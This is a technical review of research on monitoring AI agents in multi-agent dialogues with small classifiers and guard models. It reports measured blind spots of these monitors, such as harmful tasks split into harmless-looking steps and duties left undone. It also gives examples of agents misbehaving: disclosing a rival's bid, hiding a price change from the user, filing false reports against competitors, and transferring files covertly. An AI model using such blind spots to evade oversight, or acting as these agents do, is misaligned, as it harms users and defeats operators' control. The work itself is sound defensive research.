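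Real errors are seldom independent. A classifier that misreads a phrase will tend to misread it each time, so its false alarms cluster in the dialogues where the phrase occurs. In the extreme case, it would flag either all the turns of a harmless dialogue or none, and only 2% of dialogues would raise an alarm. The true figure for a classifier with clustered errors lies between 2% and 45%, and an operator can find it only by testing whole dialogues. The any-turn rule also helps detection when a dialogue contains several violations. If there are three and the classifier finds each with a probability of 50%, it will find at least one 88% of the time, assuming independence.

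Requiring two flagged turns would reduce false alarms on harmless 30-turn dialogues from 45% to 12%, with the same 2% error rate. But the buyer agent discloses the bid only once, so this stricter rule would miss the disclosure unless the classifier also flagged another turn.

Averaging has the same weakness. It is a poor way to find a single breach, because one turn with a score of 0.9 among 29 turns with scores of 0.05 gives an average of only 0.08. An average is better suited to assessing a chatbot's general conduct. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), a large model scored each pair of user message and chatbot reply separately, and the averages closely matched its scores for the full conversations.

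*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) proposes a compromise for detecting attacks on chatbots, in which the verdict depends on both the highest turn score and the build-up of suspicious turns. The turn scores come from fixed text patterns rather than a language model. On 10,654 conversations, this method found 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the rest. It also raised no alarm on 60 test conversations that each had one suspicious turn among harmless ones. The paper treats this as a success because it assumes that isolated suspicious wording is harmless. A sealed-bid rule needs the opposite behaviour, because a single message can break it. An operator could use the any-turn rule with a high threshold for such prohibitions, and a cumulative rule for conduct such as pressure or flattery, which becomes a problem only when it continues.

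False alarms need not increase with length if the system judges each conversation as a whole. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 2.7% overall and 3.2% for conversations with up to eight turns, so the rate showed no sign of rising with length. This evidence is limited, however, because there were only four false alarms in 150 harmless conversations, and half of those conversations had eight turns or fewer.

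A threshold that works on one collection may also fail on another. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the attacks in the paper's own benchmark, then ran the detectors on about 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations. The false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 20%. One detector's rate rose from 11.6% to 20% when its threshold was set on a paraphrased version of the same benchmark.

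### Detection scores on human-style conversations

ReNoVi provides the clearest test of small fine-tuned models on single turns. Zhan and colleagues trained Chinese versions of BERT and RoBERTa on about 300 of the human-written dialogues, on all of those by ChatGPT, or on both. They tested the models on about 150 other human-written dialogues. One task was to decide whether an utterance violated a norm, and another was to name the type of norm, such as apology or request. For comparison, ChatYuan, a small chat model, received only instructions. The F1 scores for BERT and ChatYuan were as follows:

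| Model and training data | Violation or not | Type of norm |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, human-written dialogues | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| BERT, ChatGPT's dialogues | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| BERT, both | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| ChatYuan, instructions only | 0.43 | 0.19 |

RoBERTa detected violations better than BERT, scoring 0.66 whether it was trained on the human-written dialogues or on ChatGPT's. Both models detected violations about as well after training on ChatGPT's dialogues as on the human-written ones, though there were nearly 30 times as many ChatGPT dialogues. These were much less useful for identifying the type of norm, perhaps partly because they contain far more criticism than the human-written dialogues. BERT did best on both tasks when trained on the two sets together, and an engineer with a few hundred labelled agent dialogues could try the same mixture. A filter's task would be harder, however, because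 Zhan and colleagues define theirs for utterances that already concern a norm, and most messages between agents concern none.

Hua and colleagues combined a small model with a large one. On SocialDial, an earlier collection of Chinese dialogues, a fine-tuned ChatYuan detected violations with an F1 of 0.63, while ChatGPT reached 0.41 with a few examples in its prompt. A simple linear classifier that received both models' outputs reached 0.74. Nearly all of the improvement over ChatYuan came from precision, which rose from 0.59 to 0.81 while recall stayed at 0.68. Long dialogues require this kind of reduction in false alarms without a loss of recall. However, the combination needs a call to a large model for every utterance, which removes much of the reason for using a small one. It was also worse than ChatGPT alone at identifying the type of norm, scoring 0.54 compared with 0.71.

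Wu and Goldwasser give only weak evidence for their claim that fine-tuning on NormHint, whose violations are meant to be subtler, improves detection. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on either NormHint or NormDial and tested it on conversations from the sitcom *Friends*. Accuracy was 16.3% without fine-tuning, 15.1% after NormDial and 17.5% after NormHint. The gain from NormHint is 13 more correct answers out of 1,096, about the size of the random error in a sample this large.

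The test is also questionable. *Friends* has no norm labels, so Wu and Goldwasser selected moments when one character's remark turned another's mood from positive to negative, and counted each as a likely violation. But bad news can spoil somebody's mood without breaking any norm, which may be one reason all three scores are so low. Because every test item counts as a violation, the accuracy figure also doesn't penalise a model for flagging harmless turns.

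Newer research has used these datasets for purposes other than detecting violations. *NormGenesis* (Hong, Choi and Kim, 2025) builds on NormDial's norms to produce 10,800 dialogues in English, Chinese and Korean, with labels for each turn. A third of these dialogues continue past the violation to a repair, such as an apology. They would be useful for training detectors, since an apology mentions a breach without committing another. However, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned their models to continue conversations in a socially appropriate way. There seem to be no newer detection scores for small models on NormDial or ReNoVi, so the figures from 2022 to 2024 may understate what current small models can do.

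### Why the question is likely to be flagged with the disclosure

About half of ChatGPT's violation labels on NormDial were wrong, many of them on turns that only led up to a violation. However, Li and colleagues report that it found 86% of the real violations in the Chinese dialogues and 99% in the English ones. These percentages may be too high, because the annotators started from ChatGPT's labels and corrected them, so they could easily have overlooked violations that ChatGPT missed.

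ChatGPT received the norm, a description of the situation and the whole dialogue before it labelled each turn, so the violation may have led it to mislabel earlier turns as violations too. A classifier given the whole packaging dialogue could make the same mistake with the supplier agent's question in turn 1, which shares its subject and most of its important words with the disclosure.

A live filter scores turn 1 before turn 2 exists, so turn 2 can't affect that score. The filter can still flag the question if it was trained on ChatGPT's uncorrected labels.

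The sliding window causes a different error, in which turns after the disclosure get the blame. With a window of three turns and the rule against disclosing a rival's bid, the filter would read the following:

| Turn to be judged | Turns in the window | Does the window contain the disclosure? | Correct label under this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: supplier agent asks | 1 | No | No violation |
| 2: buyer agent answers | 1 and 2 | Yes | Violation |
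| 3: supplier agent raises its quote | 1 to 3 | Yes | No violation |
| 4: record-keeping agent reports to the user | 2 to 4 | Yes | No violation |

A classifier that detects only whether something in the window is wrong will flag turns 2, 3 and 4. To prevent this, the input has to mark the turn to judge and present the others as context. The training data should also contain the same window several times with a different turn marked, as with the contrast pairs for norms and recipients. For example, a window containing turns 1 and 2 is labeled "no violation" when turn 1 is marked and "violation" when turn 2 is marked.

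Some operators may want a warning about the question anyway, because it invites a breach that an early warning could prevent. A separate label such as "leads up to a violation" would provide this warning without accusing the supplier agent of breaking a norm. But a test in *PsychoPass* (2026) suggests that warnings before the fact are less reliable. Llama Guard 4, a guard model with 12 billion parameters, detected 24% of the adversarial conversations when it read all six turns and 16% when the last turn was missing. Its precision also fell, from 43% to 29%.

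### Tests on dialogues between AI agents

No published study seems to test a fine-tuned small norm classifier on dialogues between AI agents. Some tests use prompted models. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), for instance, uses GPT-5-nano to judge whether an agent in a team chat with another agent is breaking its operator's rule.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied simulated agents that competed as marketers on social media, as chatbot services or as fishers on a shared lake. Each setting had written norms, such as a ban on deceptive advertising. GPT-5-mini, with instructions but no fine-tuning, read one agent's actions from the last three rounds and scored the latest round 0 for no violation, 0.5 for uncertain or 1 for a clear violation. Its judgements matched those of GPT-5.4, a more expensive judge, for 81% to 89% of the agents, but it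 flagged too few violations in all three settings. Ye and Steinhardt counted only scores of 1 as violations, which may explain some of the misses.

This result is encouraging for cheap monitors, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the judge was compared with another language model instead of people. The two models could also agree that an agent violated a norm but disagree about which round contained the violation. The judge saw only the actions of the agent in question, which is enough context to understand an advertisement but not a line like "They bid 4,200 euros".

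The study also suggests how to combine evidence about one speaker. Agents could report each other for violations, and some misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors. When a single report was enough to remove an agent, the system removed compliant agents nearly as fast as misaligned ones in two of the three settings. The best alternative tracked each agent's reliability over time and increased the penalty for repeated misconduct. It removed half as many compliant agents and the same share of misaligned ones. An operator could treat a classifier's flags similarly, blocking a message after one flag but suspending an agent only after several.

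Research on failed tasks has produced many labelled logs of agents working together, and sometimes fine-tuned models to read them, but the labels mark mistakes rather than norm violations. The methods don't transfer directly either. *ASCon* (2026) uses one prompt for both large models and a fine-tuned Qwen, and under it the model must name the most likely culprit even if no agent made an obvious mistake. This is reasonable when the task is known to have failed, but a filter using the same prompt would accuse an agent in every harmless dialogue. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) uses a format closer to a filter's, in which the model reads the history and answers yes or no about the latest step only, with a reminder not to be overly critical.

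Context is also harder to choose in agent logs, because several exchanges often run at once. If two other agents discuss delivery dates between the supplier agent's question and the buyer agent's answer, a window of the last three turns may leave out the question. *CoLFA* (2026) addresses this for failed tasks by following the handoffs between agents and grouping related steps before the model reads them. For the packaging dialogue, a simple version would select the last few messages between the same two agents instead of the last few in the log.

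## Duties left undone and rules that depend on role

In turn 4 of the packaging dialogue, the record-keeping agent sends the user a true and harmless message that leaves out the new price. This violation is an omission that no turn contains, so no choice of window will help a classifier find it. The classifier has to establish that the agent had a duty, that the time for fulfilling it had run out, and that the agent never sent the required message.

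### When an agent breaks an obligation

Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, build prohibitions and obligations from the same parts: an action that activates the norm, a target action, and a deadline counted from the end of the activating action. If the activating action ends at time *t* and the deadline is *d* units later, the two conditions are:

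- An agent breaks a prohibition if it performs the target action at some time between *t* and *t* + *d*.
- An agent breaks an obligation if *t* + *d* has passed and it performed the target action at no time in between.

A single turn can prove that an agent did something forbidden, unless agents split the act over several messages. A judge can establish that an agent failed to do something required only by checking that the action never happened during the period, so it needs the whole record, the deadline and the identity of the agent that owed the action.

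An agent can't violate an obligation whose condition was never met. In an example from *Tosca* (2017), a merchant who quotes a price must ship within five time units of payment, provided the customer pays within ten units of the quote. If the customer never pays, the merchant's commitment expires without a violation.

*ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) distinguishes several types of obligation, including achievement and maintenance obligations. An achievement obligation requires an act before a deadline, such as telling the user about a price change. A maintenance obligation, such as supervising children at all times, holds throughout a period, so a single lapse violates it. A classifier can therefore often treat it like a prohibition and look for the lapse.

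### Incomplete records

Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, set out what a monitor can conclude when it may not have seen every action. For an obligation whose deadline has passed, their definitions give the following verdicts:

| Norm | The record shows the act | No such act in a complete record | No such act in an incomplete record |
|---|---|---|---|
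| Prohibition | Broken | Kept | Unknown |
| Obligation | Kept | Broken | Unknown |

A monitor with an incomplete record can prove that an agent disclosed something, but not that it failed to, because the disclosure may be in the missing part. Criado and Such reduce this problem by inferring unseen actions. In their example, cameras cover only some of a building's corridors, and the monitor works out a robot's route based on where it next appears. A monitor of messages could do the same. If the user writes that 4,150 euros is acceptable, somebody must have told her the price.

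*Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar conditions to agents built on language models. Its judge may declare a violation only if there is a problem, a duty is due, and the record covers all relevant channels up to the deadline but contains no valid response. If the record isn't enough to decide, the verdict is "undetermined".

To test how much the record matters, researchers took 398 pairs of runs with the same rule but opposite correct verdicts, and removed one kind of evidence, such as whether an agent had received a message. In 82.4% of the pairs, the two records became identical, so any judge that gives the same answer to the same input had to get one of them wrong. Restoring the evidence separated 97.9% of the merged pairs. Both figures are high partly because the researchers organised the pairs around the kinds of evidence they removed. Still, a better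 model can't recover information that nobody logged. In a set of 360 ordinary agent logs, annotators found violations in 43 and could not decide on 29. A classifier with only two labels would have to guess on those 29.

### The record-keeping agent's duty

Applied to the packaging dialogue, the conditions give these results:

| What a judge must establish | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The price changed | Turn 3 raises the quote from 4,000 to 4,150 euros, and turn 4 reports an order | Yes |
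| This agent owed the report | Its job description, which is not part of the dialogue | Yes, if the input includes it |
| The deadline has passed | The rule gives no deadline | Unclear |
| The record is complete | Four turns, but the agent may also be able to send email | Unclear |
| The user did not receive the new price | Turn 4 leaves it out | Yes, as far as the record goes |

If the operator rewrites the rule as "state any price change in your next message to the user" and logs every channel, turn 4 is a violation. If the deadline is instead the delivery on Thursday, the agent can still fulfill the duty after turn 4, so flagging a violation at that point would be premature.

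Roles matter in the second row because the buyer and supplier agents also know the new price but break no rule by not telling the user. *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (2011) recommends naming the debtor, the agent that owes the action, to make clear who is responsible for a violation.

Whether a speaker can cancel a duty also depends on who the creditor is, meaning the party to whom the agent owes the action. According to *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), the same speaker may be able to cancel one promise but not another. If the supplier agent tells the record-keeping agent not to bother mentioning the price, the duty to tell the user still stands, but the user could cancel it with the same words. If the buyer agent reports that the user doesn't want to know, the record-keeping agent should ask her.

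Agents can also create duties during a conversation. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that agents make in their messages. If the record-keeping agent promises to warn the user about delays, it has a duty to do so even if the operator wrote no such rule. A classifier that receives only the operator's rules will miss this duty.

### The household stories

The 2024 pilot study by He and colleagues is one of the few that directly compare prohibitions with obligations. Its 80 stories are about two parents and their children, aged five and seven. Six of the ten norms, such as "You should not enter an occupied bathroom", apply to everybody. The other four, such as "Kids should not enter crawl spaces", depend on family roles. The nine volunteers who judged the stories agreed substantially (Fleiss' kappa of 0.68).

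In the prompt, the researchers told the models to assume that any event not mentioned in the story did not occur. They added this to stop the models from inventing events, but it also made the story a complete record of events, which is necessary for deciding that a duty went unfulfilled. The researchers also had to state who was a parent and who was a child.

Averaged over ChatGPT-4 (86% accurate overall), Mixtral and Llama 2, the published accuracy is 82% for prohibitions and 68% for obligations. But these averages don't fit the scores the study gives for each norm. They can be reproduced only by counting "You should not enter a couple's bedroom without knocking" as an obligation and "Kids should be supervised inside the workshop all the time" as a prohibition, whereas the study's list of norms labels them the other way round. Using the labels in the list changes the result:

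| Model | Prohibitions, as published | Obligations, as published | Prohibitions, by the list | Obligations, by the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 90.3% | 82.5% | 90.8% | 82.0% |
| Mixtral | 87.3% | 73.8% | 87.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama 2 | 68.5% | 47.8% | 53.3% | 63.0% |
| Average | 82.0% | 68.0% | 77.0% | 73.0% |

If the knocking and supervision norms are relabelled, the average gap falls from 14 points to 4, and Llama 2, the only small model, does better on obligations. Llama 2's result depends heavily on these two norms because it scored 17.5% on knocking and 93.8% on supervision. Either labelling is defensible, since the knocking rule mixes an act with an omission and constant supervision is a maintenance obligation. The study has only five norms of each type, so it can't show that obligations are harder in general.

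The comparison between role-based and general norms has a similar problem. The published averages are 85% for role-based norms and 68% for general ones, but they match the individual scores only if the role-based group includes a ban on citrus fruit in the house and leaves out the rule against disturbing the father in his study. With the groups as listed, the averages are 79% and 72%. Role-based norms may also have been easier because they apply less often. If no child enters the workshop in a story, no one can break the workshop rule, so "no violation" is an easy answer.

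The norm closest to the record-keeping agent's duty is "If the phone rings, the person closest to the phone must pick it up". All three models scored between 69% and 70% on it, so ChatGPT-4 did no better than Llama 2. In He and colleagues' sample story, the phone rings twice and nobody answers. A judge has to notice that nobody answered and work out who was closest to the phone without a floor plan.

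The models are old and were not fine-tuned. ChatGPT-4 and Llama 2 recognised compliance more reliably than violations. When a story did not involve the situation a norm covers, Mixtral sometimes replied "not applicable", although this was not one of the options. The researchers suggest adding it in future, which would let an operator distinguish a duty that never arose from one that an agent fulfilled.

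### Stories with bystanders

Chowdhury and colleagues tested five newer models that process both images and text: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion parameters) and InternVL3 (14 billion). They used five norms, including queuing, punctuality and giving up a seat to an elderly person. For each norm, GPT-4o wrote six stories of about 100 words and turned them into four-panel comic strips. In some stories a character follows the norm, with or without praise, and in others a character breaks it and bystanders ignore the violation, gently advise the character or scold them. The models answered eight questions about each story, such as whether somebody violated the norm.

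On average, the models answered 95.3% of the questions correctly for the written stories and 83.6% for the comics. The hardest stories involved a metanorm, a norm about how to respond when others break norms. In these stories, a bystander scolds both the violator and the other bystanders who said nothing. Median accuracy on them was 75%, compared with 95.8% for stories about ordinary violations and 90.6% for stories about compliance.

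A metanorm of this kind obliges bystanders to respond when somebody else breaks a norm, so the reader has to recognise the first violation before they can see that the bystanders' silence is also one. The stories make this easier by describing the scolding, which points to the omission. A log of agent messages would rarely contain such a hint.

The models did better on violation stories than on compliance stories, the reverse of the pilot study's result. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Chowdhury and colleagues averaged accuracy over all eight questions, including who the norm applied to and whether anyone received praise. Their accuracy for violation stories therefore doesn't measure what share of violations the models found.

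### Guard models and missing actions

The most direct evidence on omissions comes from Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*. They studied agents that write code or operate a computer terminal, where an omission can be a security risk. In one run, an agent added a "Remember me" option to a login page and passed the functional tests. Every action it took was acceptable, but it did not make the server reject expired sessions. Of the runs by the model GLM-5.3 that passed functional tests, 57% left a safety duty unfulfilled and 30% contained a forbidden action, according to labels from GPT-5.6 Sol.

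Feng and colleagues then built ObligationBench, which contains 240 real agent runs. Half of them end with one to five duties undone, 339 in total, and the other half with none. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the labels and two experienced engineers corrected them. A guard model reads the task and the complete run, and has to list the missing actions. These are some of the results:

| Model | Missing actions found | Listed actions that were correct | Lists with no errors | Clean runs wrongly flagged |
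|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 73% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 87% | 9% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32% | 90% | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 6% | 40% | 1% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 0% | – | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 15% | 51% | 1% | 27% |
| ObligationGuard (fine-tuned Qwen3-8B) | 58% | 83% | 22% | 11% |

Existing guard models, whose training concentrates on forbidden actions, found almost nothing. Llama Guard 3 returned an empty list for every run.

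ObligationGuard is the proposed remedy. Its training data came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote 10,000 templates, each with a task, its safety requirements and the duties to leave undone, and then generated runs to match. In one template, an agent decrypts a backup into a temporary file and never deletes it. Because the template specifies the omission, the label is known before the run is generated. Training on 40,000 of these runs nearly quadrupled the share of missing actions that Qwen3-8B found. The share was 45% when the same generator produced the training runs without templates, and 32% with only 5,000 training examples. A company could adapt the method by choosing a duty, such as reporting a price change, and generating purchasing dialogues in which the agent fulfils or omits it.

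ObligationGuard's results should be read with some caution because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the training data, drafted the benchmark's labels and decided whether a model's answer matched them. ObligationGuard may have learned to reproduce what GPT-5.6 Sol labels as a duty. That can't fully explain the results, however, since GPT-5.6 Sol itself found fewer than half of the missing actions. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many runs are clean. ObligationGuard flagged 86% of the runs with a missing action and 11% of the others, so if one run in ten left a duty undone, only about 47% of its flags would be right.

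Five large prompted models found fewer of the missing actions when the duty to act arose earlier in the run. They found 43% when the earliest duty arose at most four actions before the end, and 25% when it arose more than 16 actions before the end. Recall also fell from 58% with one missing action to 24% with five. These two effects probably overlap, because the first duty is likely to arise earlier in a run with more duties.

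Feng and colleagues also let a coding agent read each guard model's list before finishing its work. With no list, 6.5% of the agent's 186 solutions both worked and passed the security tests. A general reminder to check for safety problems raised this to 8.1%, a list from Claude Opus 4.8 to 12.4%, and one from ObligationGuard to 15.1%. The last two results differ by only five tasks, but a small model at least seems able to match a much larger one on this test.

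Each of these runs involves a single agent, and the deadline is always the end of the run. In a dialogue between agents, a deadline can fall partway through, and each duty belongs to a particular speaker. But the guard models had to infer the duties from the task, whereas a purchasing company can write them down.

### Checking for presence

Language models have trouble with omissions even when nothing has to be inferred. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (*AbsenceBench*, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with lines missing, and asked which lines were gone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an average F1 of only 69.6%, while the three models also tested on finding inserted lines scored at least 86% on that task. Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is the attention mechanism, which connects a word to other words in the input and has nothing to connect to where a line is missing. Putting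 a marker in each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation.

A monitor can overlook a duty left undone, but it can instead check whether the required action is present. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives an example from clinical notes. A judge that assessed the whole note overlooked a missing fact, but a separate check for each fact caught the omission.

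For agent dialogues, a small classifier could answer two such questions about every turn, while ordinary code keeps track of the duty:

| Turn | Does it change the price? | Does it tell the user the new price? | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | None |
| 2 | No | No | None |
| 3 | Yes | No | Open |
| 4 | No | No | Broken, if the deadline is the next message to the user |

The classifier doesn't have to detect an absence, but its errors can still cause the system to miss omissions. If it recognises 90% of price changes and mislabels 5% of other messages to the user as reports of the new price, the system will catch 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 86% of omissions when the deadline is the next message. If the agent has three messages in which to report the change, the figure falls to 77%, because each message is another chance to wrongly mark the duty as fulfilled.

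No published study seems to have tested this design with a small classifier, but Yu and colleagues tried something similar with a large model, which extracted facts such as who had received which message. Fixed rules then determined the verdict. This method was right in 87.1% of 720 runs, compared with 80.6% for a language model that was given the duties and judged directly.

Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, go further and check for omissions before the assistant acts. In their system for in-car assistants, a language model translates the written policy into rules once, and code then calculates which actions the assistant must still take. If the assistant plans to switch on the air conditioning and the policy requires closing any window that is more than 20% open, the code lists the windows to close and returns the plan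 for revision. The same check on a draft of turn 4 could have prompted the assistant to add the price before the user received the message.

The gains were modest. The assistant succeeded at least once in three attempts on 80% of the 30 test tasks, up from 67% for the baseline, but it succeeded all three times on only 53%, up from 50%. It also took 19 seconds per turn instead of 3. Bouchekir and colleagues note that the checks do nothing when no rule covers the task. A fine-tuned model like ObligationGuard, which infers duties from the task, could help in those cases.

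## Harm spread over several steps and several agents

A prohibition can also be broken without any single message showing it. Suppose there are only two bidders, the supplier agent at 4,000 euros and its rival at 4,200. The buyer agent tells the supplier agent, "You are the lower of the two bidders." Later, the record-keeping agent tells the supplier agent, "The two bids are 200 euros apart." The first message reveals only that the rival bid more than 4,000 euros, and the second only that it bid 3,800 or 4,200. Together, the two agents' messages reveal the rival's exact bid.

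A classifier that judges each message alone will probably pass both messages, and combining its scores afterwards doesn't help. If the second message had gone to the rival instead, neither bidder could have worked out the other's price. The classifier would have no reason to change either score, so no rule that uses only the scores can distinguish the breach from the harmless exchange.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines the distinction formally. A record contains direct harm if one message realises a harmful intent by itself, so a monitor needs no context. In the other case, a set *I* of messages has contents *cᵢ* that realise a harmful intent *h* only when combined: ⋃ *cᵢ* ⊨ *h*, for *i* in *I*. Here *I* contains the two messages about the bids, and *h* is telling the supplier agent what its rival bid.

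The same problem arises with actions. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) gives the example of copying an image, which is harmless in a backup but malicious as part of a secret data transfer. In one test, a large model that saw only an agent's low-level actions judged a covert file transfer harmless. When it could also read the agent's reasoning, it recognised the intent.

A trajectory-level classifier takes the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results and assigns one label to the whole. *AgentDoG* (2026), a study from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports that guard models such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, by contrast, mainly classify the last message in a conversation, even when they are given the earlier ones.

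### Guard models on divided tasks

In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how guard models classify tasks that have a harmful goal but consist of steps that look legitimate on their own. Their benchmark has 2,653 such tasks for agents that operate a computer. The researchers ran candidate tasks in isolated environments, had two large models check them, and then reviewed them by hand.

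The guard models read descriptions of the steps, without any record of an agent carrying them out. They first received one step, then the first two joined together, and so on. These are the shares of tasks they flagged as unsafe:

| Guard model | First step | Two steps | Three steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 4.1% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion) | 2.3% | 5.3% | 11.5% | 16.6% |
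| Qwen3Guard (4 billion) | 1.4% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 0.9% | 3.5% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

When given four steps, Llama Guard 3 flagged 35% of the 1,296 tasks that have at least four. It flagged a smaller share of the full set when given all steps, but the two rates cover different sets of tasks, so the difference doesn't mean that additional steps made detection worse.

Each step in the benchmark is meant to look harmless, so the low rates for the first step are not really a failure. The last column is more worrying, because the best guard model missed 73% of the tasks even when it saw every step. This figure is hard to interpret for two reasons. The test had no harmless tasks for comparison, so some of the rise may occur because guard models flag longer technical text more often. Many tasks also ask the agent to fill in missing content, and the harm may become explicit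 only in what the agent writes. A guard model that read the finished work might detect more.

### Training data or model size

The three versions of Qwen3Guard flagged nearly the same share of complete tasks, though the largest has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. Feng and colleagues infer that the kind of training data, rather than capacity, limits these models.

The comparison supports only half of this claim. A larger model of the same family did no better in this size range, but the researchers did not retrain any model, so they could not show that different data would help. The descriptions may also have lacked the evidence that any model would need. Llama Guard 3 flagged more tasks than the Qwen3Guard of the same size, which could reflect its training data or a lower threshold for calling something unsafe.

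A better test is to train small models on records of agents at work and compare them with the same models before that training. The AgentDoG study did this with three general models of 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, all small by the definition used here.

### AgentDoG

AgentDoG's training set contains more than 100,000 artificial trajectories. For each one, a planning model received a source of risk, a type of agent failure and a type of resulting harm, and designed a task around them using tools from a library of about 10,000. The plan also specified where the risk would appear and whether the agent would handle it safely. Other models then wrote the user's request, the tool results and the agent's responses. Automatic checks rejected about 48% of the generated trajectories, for example because a tool call was malformed or the events didn't fit the label. The three models learned to label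 each trajectory "safe" or "unsafe".

The researchers tested them on ATBench, a set of 500 trajectories with an average of nine turns, half of them unsafe. The same procedure produced ATBench and the training data, but with different tools. R-Judge and ASSE-Safety are test sets by other researchers. The percentages below are accuracies:

| Model | ATBench | R-Judge | ASSE-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
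| Qwen3 (4 billion), before training | 61.6% | 68.4% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion), as AgentDoG | 92.8% | 91.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), before training | 59.4% | 68.4% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), as AgentDoG | 87.4% | 91.7% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), before training | 49.6% | 53.7% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), as AgentDoG | 87.6% | 78.2% | 81.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 53.3% | 61.2% | 54.5% |
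| Qwen3 (235 billion), prompted | 84.6% | 85.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 90.0% | 90.8% | 77.4% |

Training on agent data raised accuracy by about 20 points or more in every case, including on the two outside test sets. This is much stronger evidence than the AgentHazard comparison that training data matters. But size also matters when models receive only a prompt, since the large Qwen3 scored 17 to 23 points higher than the small one in the table. Suitable training seems to have made up for the small model's size.

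Llama Guard 3 flagged no safe trajectories on ATBench but detected only 7% of the unsafe ones. The researchers attribute such misses to unsafe steps in the middle of a trajectory, which the older guard models tend to overlook.

AgentDoG may still be poorly prepared to detect harm that arises only from several steps together. *AgentDoG* defines a trajectory as unsafe exactly when at least one of its steps is unsafe, and its plans specify a point where the agent goes wrong. A model trained on such data learns to find one bad step in a long record. In the two-bid example, the second message would count as unsafe only if the annotator considered the first when judging it.

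*BraveGuard* (2026) instead labels each execution record as a whole, on the grounds that an action's safety may depend on which files the agent read beforehand or what it sent over the network afterwards. The annotations also identify which connections between steps support the verdict. BraveGuard uses these records to train versions of Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard, the two families that did badly on AgentHazard.

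The researchers trained separate versions of AgentDoG to explain unsafe trajectories, but these were less accurate at identifying what the agent had done wrong. The 4-billion-parameter version identified the source of the risk in 82% of cases, but chose the right type of failure, out of 14, in only 32%. The large general models chose the right type in 14% to 22% of cases. The types include unauthorised disclosure and failure to act, so this label comes closest to identifying the broken norm. An operator who wants to know which rule an agent broke would need a further check.

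The later version, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), described in its title as lightweight, also judges complete trajectories. Its researchers cleaned the training data more thoroughly and added written rationales. They trained the model first on labelled examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

### Later scores for AgentDoG

Later studies have not reproduced AgentDoG's high score on ATBench. *StepGuard* (2026) reports an accuracy of 61.9% for the 4-billion-parameter version, compared with 92.8% in the original study. The two studies report similar accuracy on R-Judge (88.7% and 91.8%), so a general mistake in running the model is unlikely. It is more likely that ATBench changed. The accuracy of ShieldAgent, another guard model, also fell on ATBench, but by much less, from 76.0% to 64.6%. This suggests that AgentDoG had benefited from the similarity between its training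 data and the original test.

*StepGuard* also tested guard models on single steps. AgentDoG averaged 74.1% on three sets of whole trajectories but only 52.5% on two sets of steps. TS-Guard, a 7-billion-parameter model, did better on steps (84.0%) than on trajectories (71.5%). An engineer should therefore test a guard model on whichever it will classify in use, single steps or whole trajectories. *DriftNet* (2026) points out that ATBench has no labels for individual steps, so it can't be used for step-level tests.

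### UniGuard and multi-agent records

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) introduces UniGuard, a guard model with only 0.6 billion parameters, small even for a small language model. UniGuard appears to be the first of these guard models trained partly on records of several agents working together. Pham and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 1,000 cases from public safety datasets in several forms, such as a conversation, a record of one agent or a record of several. This produced 8,482 training examples, including 1,994 multi-agent records, about half of them unsafe. In one, a reviewing agent ignores a privacy warning and private data leaks.

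Training started from the smallest Qwen3Guard and combined ordinary classification with a contrastive loss. For each example, the loss compares its similarity *s* to another version of the same case with its similarity to everything else in the batch:

loss = −ln(e^(*s*₊/τ) / Σ e^(*s*/τ))

Here *s*₊ is the similarity to the other version, the sum covers all the comparisons, and τ is 0.07. With only one unrelated example, a similarity of 0.8 to the other version and 0.6 to the unrelated example gives a loss of 0.06, while equal similarities give 0.69. The loss trains the model to represent a leak in a chat and the same leak in an agent record similarly. Versions match only if they also have the same label, so unlike ClarityEthic's loss, this one doesn't pull violations and compliant actions together.

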